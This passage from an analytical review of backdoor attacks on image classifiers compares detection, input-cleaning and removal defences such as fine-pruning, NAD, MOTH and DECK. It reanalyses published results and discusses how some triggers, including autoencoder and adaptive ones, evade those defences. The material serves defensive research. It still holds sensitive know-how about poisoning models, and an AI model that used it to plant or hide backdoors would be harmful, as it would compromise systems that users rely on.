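so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The new detector averaged 0.97 when it could compare many inputs with each other. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this fell to 0.70, and a version that judged each input separately scored 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best older defence.

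The low scores at 0.1% may partly reflect weak attacks. If a backdoor works only 40% of the time, even a perfect defence can't score more than 0.70. However, the evaluation used the threshold that gave each detector its best DER. A real defender has no labelled set of triggered inputs to find that threshold with, so the scores are probably too high for all the detectors that need one.

Even a benchmark uses attacks that aren't adapted to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the trigger to avoid it. Tests of evasion also rarely include a defender who knows how the attack works. If the attack uses an autoencoder, for example, such a defender could train a detector on that autoencoder's output or check the frequency spectrum.

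### Cleaning inputs before classification

A defender can also try to destroy the trigger without first detecting it. Compression and resizing remove fine detail with little computation. Februus cuts out the area that Grad-CAM marks as most important and uses a generative network to fill the hole. This suits a patch trigger, but with Chen's triggers the heat map still highlights the main content of the picture, so Februus would remove the object the model is supposed to recognise.

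Diffusion-based cleaning adds noise to the whole image and lets a diffusion model remove it. The hope is that the trigger disappears along with the noise. How much noise this takes depends on how well the classifier has learned the trigger. Suppose a trigger changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 1.3 grey levels, about the limit in *LIRA*. The total length of the change is

1.3 × √3,072 ≈ 72

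Random noise with a spread of σ grey levels typically has a length of only σ in any one direction. A classifier that responded perfectly to the trigger's direction could therefore detect the trigger until the noise reached dozens of grey levels, enough to obscure much of the picture. Real classifiers are less precise, so less noise may be enough, but a trigger that people can't see may still be hard to remove with noise.

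Diffusion-based cleaning redraws an image to look like an ordinary photograph. This should remove odd pixel patterns more easily than the colour tone of low sunlight, which already looks ordinary. InvLBA's triggers, which already come from a diffusion model, largely survived this cleaning in training images.

Cleaning lowers accuracy because the defender has to process every image, including the clean ones, and may change details the classifier needs. In the *Lilith* experiments, JPEG compression, resizing and added noise hardly lowered clean accuracy, but the backdoor still worked. SampDetox, which purifies images with diffusion models, also lowered accuracy only slightly, but the attack was generally more successful against it than against methods that retrain the model. Abbasi and colleagues add that defences at this stage slow every prediction.

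Using an autoencoder to clean images carries a small extra risk. If the victim model has learned an autoencoder's mark as its trigger and the defender happens to use the same trained autoencoder, perhaps from the same public repository, cleaning could add the trigger to clean images.

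## Can these backdoors be removed from a trained model?

Removal methods can often stop the attacker's own trigger from working, sometimes while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points. It is less certain that they remove the underlying weakness. Few tests use triggers that a trained generator makes for each image.

The defender usually has a trained model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled pictures, often 5% the size of the training set, but doesn't know the trigger or the target label. Training a new model on these pictures alone would be safer, but there are rarely enough of them to make it accurate.

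Fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little longer on the clean pictures, does not reliably remove the backdoor. None of these pictures contains the trigger, and the model already classifies them well, so there is little pressure on it to change its response to the trigger. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned 16 models backdoored with five different attacks, the average attack success rate fell only from 97.16% to 67.13%. Abbasi and colleagues note that backdoors planted directly in a model's weights can also survive fine-tuning. Better methods depend on guessing which neurons, or which changes to a picture, belong to the backdoor.

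### What each method changes

In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean pictures through the model, deletes the neurons with the lowest activations and fine-tunes what is left. These neurons are deleted because they may respond only to the trigger. If the backdoor uses neurons that also respond to ordinary textures, pruning will not remove them.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) targets sensitive neurons instead of rarely active ones. It changes the neurons' weights slightly, in the direction that most increases the error on clean images, and learns a mask value for each neuron. It then deletes the neurons with small mask values, which it treats as compromised. This works best if the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive neurons.

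Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, explain why pruning often misses its target. The ideal score for a neuron n would be its trigger-activated change, the average difference that the trigger makes to its activation a_n:

TAC_n = average of a_n(G(x)) − a_n(x)

A defender without triggered pictures can't calculate how strongly a trigger affects each neuron, and must use a substitute measure, such as how inactive or sensitive the neuron is. Iwahana and colleagues report that these substitutes often agree poorly with the true values, so the defender deletes useful neurons and leaves compromised ones in place.

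Neural attention distillation (NAD) adjusts weights throughout the network. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model and uses it as a teacher. The original model, the student, then trains on clean pictures to lower

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · Σ ‖A_l(x) − A′_l(x)‖²

where A_l and A′_l are the student's and teacher's attention maps at layer l, which summarise where in the picture that layer is most active. The student can end up cleaner than the teacher, but a bad teacher limits the result. On 34 models poisoned with photo filters, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from 17 and NAD from 21.

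ABS and MOTH add new training pictures. ABS, the scanner that looks for single suspicious neurons, reconstructs a trigger from the neurons it finds. The defender puts this trigger on clean pictures, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them. This method, called unlearning, depends on the reconstructed trigger having much the same effect as the real one.

MOTH can be used without knowing which class the attacker chose. For a pair of classes, it uses Neural Cleanse to find one small trigger that makes the model classify pictures of the first class as the second, and another that does the reverse. It then trains the model on both kinds of altered picture with their correct labels. *BELT* (2023) describes the purpose as making the model use the picture's own characteristics instead of shortcuts to a target label.

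### Fine-pruning against the denoising autoencoder

Wang and colleagues tried fine-pruning on their own attack and three older ones. After they pruned 30% of the neurons, the *BadNets* patch no longer worked on either dataset. The blended pattern's success rate fell by 32% on ImageNet and 83% on faces.

Their own triggers mostly still worked. On ImageNet, the success rate fell by an average of 4.82% across the three kinds of mark, and the lowest rate was 91.08%. On MS-Celeb-1M, the average fall was 14.15% and the lowest rate was 81.01%.

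They also report that the striped SIG trigger succeeded no more than 70% of the time after pruning, a small drop from 77.73% on ImageNet and 74.40% on faces. So two of the three triggers that cover the whole picture resisted pruning fairly well on ImageNet, and part of the attack's resistance may come from its coverage rather than from having a different trigger for each picture.

The autoencoder's changes follow edges and textures, so the neurons that detect these changes are probably active on clean pictures too. Fine-pruning would then keep those neurons, whether the victim model had learned the remains of the attacker's mark or the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

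### DECK's hardening loop

DECK keeps MOTH's training procedure but replaces the small patches with its own pervasive triggers, which it makes by changing an image's features and decoding the result. The loop has four steps:

1. Choose a pair of classes, favouring pairs whose class distance is likely to grow the most.
2. Search for a transformation that makes the current model confuse one class with the other.
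3. Apply it to clean pictures, give them their correct labels and train the model on them together with unaltered pictures.
4. Repeat the search on the updated model.

The fourth step matters because a model can learn to resist one set of altered pictures while staying vulnerable to slightly different ones, which a new search can find.

Tao and colleagues explain the benefit geometrically. Suppose the centres of two classes are a distance D apart in feature space, and a straight decision boundary passes through the midpoint between them. If the boundary is tilted by an angle θ from the perpendicular, the shortest distance from either centre to the boundary is

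(D / 2) · cos θ

With D = 10, this distance is 5 for a perpendicular boundary but only 2.5 for one tilted by 60 degrees, so an attacker can cross the tilted boundary with a smaller change. MOTH trains in both directions between two classes to make the boundary closer to perpendicular, hence its full name, model orthogonalization.

A real network's boundaries are curved, and training also moves the class centres, so the formula only illustrates the aim. It still explains why hardening can work without identifying the target label, since any pair of classes with a short route between them is worth training on. DECK took an average of 22 minutes on five normally trained classifiers, compared with 66 for MOTH and 46 for training the original model. NAD and ANP took about two minutes or less.

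### How the methods compare on planted backdoors

Tao and colleagues gave every method 5% of the original training data. Eight of their 16 models carried DFST, the low-sun attack, and the other eight carried a blended pattern, SIG stripes, WaNet or an attack called Clean Label. The third and fourth columns of the table split their published averages into these two groups.

| Method | Attack success, all 16 models | Eight DFST models | Eight other models | Clean accuracy |
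|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.16% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 86.42% |
| Fine-pruning | 49.09% | 68.5% | 29.7% | 82.61% |
| ANP | 45.96% | 81.4% | 10.5% | 82.14% |
| ABS | 41.38% | 59.3% | 23.4% | 84.10% |
| MOTH | 31.68% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 84.00% |
| NAD | 31.03% | 57.3% | 4.8% | 83.60% |
| DECK | 4.90% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 84.59% |

DECK has the lowest average success rate in both groups and lowers clean accuracy by 1.83 points, less than any other method in the table. But its large overall lead comes mainly from the DFST models. On the other eight models, NAD and MOTH reduced the average success rate to about 5% and 6%, which many defenders would consider good enough. The overall gap would have been much smaller if DFST had made up a quarter of the models instead of half.

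DFST is a hard test because its designers trained it to resist scanners that reconstruct triggers from single neurons. It also suits DECK, since a sunset style mostly changes colour tone and DECK tends to produce such changes.

Mode connectivity repair (MCR), another method in the comparison, mixes the weights of the poisoned model, w₁, with those of a fine-tuned copy, w₂:

w(t) = (1 − t)² · w₁ + 2t(1 − t) · θ + t² · w₂

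The defender trains the extra weights θ on clean pictures and picks the value of t between 0 and 1 that gives the best clean accuracy. After MCR, the attacks still had an average success rate of 48.83%. MCR did badly on DFST. Tao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had failed to remove the backdoor, so both ends of the path still contained it.

### Did detoxification weaken the other methods?

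DFST uses controlled detoxification to train away simple cues, such as a purple tint, that a defender could easily reconstruct. More rounds of detoxification should therefore make the backdoor harder to remove. The table shows the attack success rate that remained on CIFAR-10 after each method.

| Method | ResNet-32, one round | ResNet-32, three rounds | VGG13, one round | VGG13, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
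| Fine-pruning | 62.89% | 47.44% | 51.11% | 85.67% |
| ANP | 20.67% | 90.11% | 89.56% | 96.11% |
| ABS | 84.11% | 37.78% | 33.78% | 66.67% |
| NAD | 60.44% | 17.33% | 24.56% | 55.33% |
| DECK | 14.22% | 12.22% | 2.00% | 5.67% |

On VGG13, the extra rounds made the backdoor harder for every method to remove. MOTH's results worsened most, from 5.33% to more than 50%. On ResNet-32, ANP did much worse after three rounds, but fine-pruning, ABS and NAD did better.

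The results on STL-10 are also mixed. With more rounds of detoxification, the attack's success rate after MOTH rose from 60.89% to 71.56% on ResNet-32 and from 62.67% to 86.56% on VGG13, while its success rate after fine-pruning fell on both networks. Each figure comes from a single poisoned model, so some of these differences may be chance. Tao and colleagues did not test a DFST model without detoxification, so their results can't show how much of the attack's resistance comes from the first round.

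### Where the headline figure comes from

The abstract of the DECK paper states that the method reduces the success of six pervasive attacks from 99.06% to 1.94%. The sixth attack uses photo filters, and its 34 models came from the TrojAI competition. DECK removed the backdoor from all 34, leaving an average success rate of 0.55%. MOTH repaired 28 of them, and ANP and ABS repaired 15 each. Averaging over all 50 models gives

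(16 × 4.90% + 34 × 0.55%) / 50 = 1.94%

The calculation is correct, but photo filters account for 68% of it. Weighting the six attacks equally would give an average of about 3%. For a generator like DFST's, the most relevant figure is 7.5%, and the worst single result was 14.22%.

The choice of attacks matters more than the averaging. DFST and WaNet change the pixels of each picture differently, but neither has an objective that makes its triggers exclusive. The blended pattern, the stripes and the photo filters each apply one fixed rule or pattern to every picture. Clean Label's trigger is a 2 × 2 grid in one corner, so it isn't pervasive when the attacker uses it. The tests leave out the Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor, LIRA, the hidden string and the denoising autoencoder.

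It is hard to predict how well DECK would work against exclusive triggers. Each of its searches looks for one transformation that works on most pictures of a class, and there may be no such transformation if the backdoor responds to a trigger only on the picture it was generated for. Hardening could still help if all the triggers move the features in a similar direction.

*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) tests MOTH against a backdoor that depends on a harmless feature of the picture as well as on the trigger. Adding the trigger to every picture in a class therefore doesn't change the model's prediction for all of them, and MOTH may fail to find a meaningful trigger to train on. On one task, the attack still succeeded 94.7% of the time after repair when the attacker had supplied data, and 97.3% when the attacker had supplied the model. On the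 other tasks, MOTH weakened the backdoor somewhat, but clean accuracy also fell. DECK chooses class pairs in much the same way, so it could have the same problem.

### Does a larger class distance mean a safer model?

Clean models have no planted trigger to test, so Tao and colleagues judge hardening by class distance. They measure it with DECK's own generator, which could favour models hardened with DECK. To check for this bias, they repeat the measurement with photo filters and, in a separate experiment, with MOTH's small triggers. The table gives the results for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Each row uses its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

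| Measured with | Original model | After MOTH | After DECK |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECK's triggers | 22.62 | 25.92 | 34.60 |
| Photo filters | 39.04 | 42.78 | 58.14 |
| MOTH's triggers | 53.49 | 109.70 | 64.29 |

DECK still outperforms MOTH on filters, which neither method trained on. MOTH does better on its own patch-like triggers, where it doubles the distance and DECK increases it by only a fifth. A hardened model therefore resists the kind of change it was trained on and similar ones, but not every kind.

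Tao and colleagues' main score for DECK in this experiment is the average percentage gain in distance across the 90 class pairs, which is 52.66% with its own triggers and 20.42% with filters. The table shows a larger rise for filters, 49%, because that figure is the increase in the average distance. For example, if one pair starts at a distance of 10 and gains nothing while another starts at 70 and gains 70%, the average distance rises by 61%, but the average gain is only 35%.

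The same must have happened here, so class pairs that were already far apart gained proportionally more. A defender would want the opposite, because the closest pairs are the easiest to attack. The pattern was reversed on a ResNet-32 trained on house numbers, where the average gain in the filter measure was 148.35% but the average distance rose by only 79%. Reporting the smallest distance between any two classes, before and after hardening, would be more informative than either average.

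### An attacker who knows about DECK

Tao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimises a trigger pattern while DECK hardens the same model, so the backdoor has to form despite the defence. One loss term rewards the target label and another keeps the pattern small.

| Measure | 20% of the data poisoned | 50% of the data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before repair | 60.43% | 74.94% |
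| Attack success after DECK | 9.94% | 4.42% |
| Clean accuracy before repair | 83.64% | 67.86% |
| Clean accuracy after DECK | 83.94% | 75.71% |

DECK removed most of the backdoor's effect, but the backdoor was weak to begin with. It worked much less reliably than the ordinary attacks, which succeeded more than 92% of the time before repair. The poisoned model was also 8 to 24 points less accurate than a clean model of this kind, which reaches 91.52%, so a user who checked its accuracy would notice the loss. Tao and colleagues explain that planting the backdoor conflicts with hardening the model, because the attacker needs a short route to the target class and hardening lengthens such routes.

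The experiment is encouraging for defenders, but it covers only one small network, one dataset and one way of adapting the attack. An attacker might do better with a trigger that DECK's generator can't produce, such as very narrow stripes or a pattern that depends on the picture. The penalty on large patterns may also have weakened the attack, and some attackers would accept a more visible trigger if it survived the defense.

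### Other inputs may still reach the target label

All these tests count a backdoor as removed once the original trigger stops working. Abad and colleagues argue that this standard is too weak. They search for alternative triggers, which are other pixel changes that move a picture's features in the same direction as the original trigger.

To check that the direction matters, they took a model backdoored with a *BadNets* patch, extracted its features for 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and moved those features step by step in that direction. The target label's average probability rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the real trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

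They then repaired backdoored ResNet-18 models with either NAD or BAN and repeated the search. BAN, a method from 2024, disturbs the model's neurons during fine-tuning to suppress those that push predictions towards the target label.

| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
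| *BadNets* patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended pattern | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues claim in their introduction that the success rate stays above 90% after defences, but for these two methods the rate was between 63% and 87%. This is still far above the rates for the original triggers, which were mostly close to the 10% expected from guessing.

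The last row shows that both methods greatly weakened the Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor, so using a different trigger for each picture doesn't make a backdoor impossible to remove. However, the NAD test favored the defender, because Abad and colleagues trained the teacher on the whole clean dataset. A defender who had such a teacher could use it instead of the repaired model.

They also tried unlearning with the real trigger, as if the defender had recovered it. Fine-tuning on triggered pictures with correct labels reduced the success of most triggers to near chance. It didn't fully remove the input-aware backdoor, which they attribute to its triggers differing between pictures. Alternative triggers often still worked on the other models.

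### Backdoor or ordinary adversarial example?

Since this search works on one picture at a time, it may be finding ordinary adversarial examples. The results would be much more informative with a control that runs the same search on a model that never had a backdoor, but Abad and colleagues report none. They do show that the original triggers have no effect on clean models, but not whether a search could find new ones that do.

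Other measurements suggest that such a search might often succeed. Tao and colleagues cut the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-20 to 0.00% by optimising a change of up to 8 grey levels per pixel for each CIFAR-10 picture. Those attacks only had to cause an error, whereas an alternative trigger has to produce one particular label. Even so, a success rate of 63% to 87% on a repaired model could largely reflect a weakness that clean models share. Abad and colleagues also don't make clear whether their search could change pixels by up to 8 or up to 32 levels in the BAN and NAD tests, which makes a large difference.

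DECK probably wouldn't stop this kind of search either. The hardened ResNet-20 also had 0.00% accuracy under the same attack. DECK trains a model against transformations that work on many pictures at once, which doesn't make it resistant to changes tailored to each picture.

These searches also require access to the repaired model's weights, which the attacker needs to optimise each picture. A planted trigger is valuable because it works without that access. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest evidence for their view would be a single alternative trigger that worked across many pictures and models, and they leave the search for one to future work.

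In a last experiment, they tried unlearning by generating alternative triggers, fine-tuning the model on them with correct labels, and then searching for new ones. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, new triggers limited to 8 grey levels still succeeded 95% to 99% of the time for the patch, the blended pattern and WaNet. The rate for the input-aware backdoor was 10.39%, but there was little to remove, because an ordinary targeted search with the same limit had succeeded 22.34% of the time before any unlearning. With a limit of 32 levels, the input-aware rate after unlearning was 73.75%.

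Fine-tuning on one batch of triggers may not be enough to remove the backdoor. DECK's loop searches again after each update, as does adversarial training. Abad and colleagues ran only one round, so their experiment doesn't rule out that more rounds would work.

### Repairing the features instead of the trigger

Abad and colleagues propose that defences act on the backdoor's direction or region in feature space rather than on any particular trigger. They don't build such a defence, but Iwahana and colleagues had already published one along these lines in November 2025. Their method works on the features that the model's last layer turns into one score per class, and it never reconstructs a picture with a trigger.

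For each class k, the method looks for the smallest shift s that would move every clean picture in the defender's set into that class. If h_i is the feature vector of picture i and w_k holds the last layer's weights for class k, the shift has to satisfy

(w_k − w_j) · (h_i + s) ≥ 0 for every picture i and every other class j

With only two classes, the shortest shift is easy to calculate. Suppose w_k − w_j is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the picture furthest from class k scores 20 higher for class j than for class k. The shortest shift that makes up this difference points along (3, 4). It is (2.4, 3.2), since 3 × 2.4 + 4 × 3.2 = 20, and its length is 20 / 5 = 4.

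With more classes, the method solves a convex optimisation problem, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Iwahana and colleagues prove that a solution exists if the number of other classes is smaller than the number of features and the differences between the class weights are independent. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, which is enough for CIFAR-10 or the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The proof doesn't cover a ResNet-18 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, although a solution may exist there too.

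A planted backdoor should make the target class unusually easy to reach, so the method picks the class whose shift is exceptionally short. It then fine-tunes the model to classify clean pictures correctly both with and without that shift, s_p, added to their features:

ℓ(c(h), y) + ℓ(c(h + s_p), y)

where c is the last layer. This resembles unlearning with an inverted trigger, except that the defender adds the trigger's presumed effect to the features and never needs to know what it looks like.

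This should suit input-specific triggers better than a search for one pixel pattern, if the different triggers shift the features in a similar way. Iwahana and colleagues tested their method on attacks including WaNet, LIRA and an input-dependent attack, and report that it suppressed backdoors better than existing methods on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet.

An attacker could exploit some weaknesses in the method. The hardest picture for each rival class sets the length of the shift, so a few unusual pictures could hide a short route that works for all the rest. If the attacker gives every class its own target, no class may stand out. A clean model with a natural backdoor could also have one class unusually easy to reach, though repairing that model would probably do little harm. Running Abad and colleagues' search on models repaired in this way, with clean models as a control,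 would directly test whether a repair in feature space closes the routes that other methods leave open.
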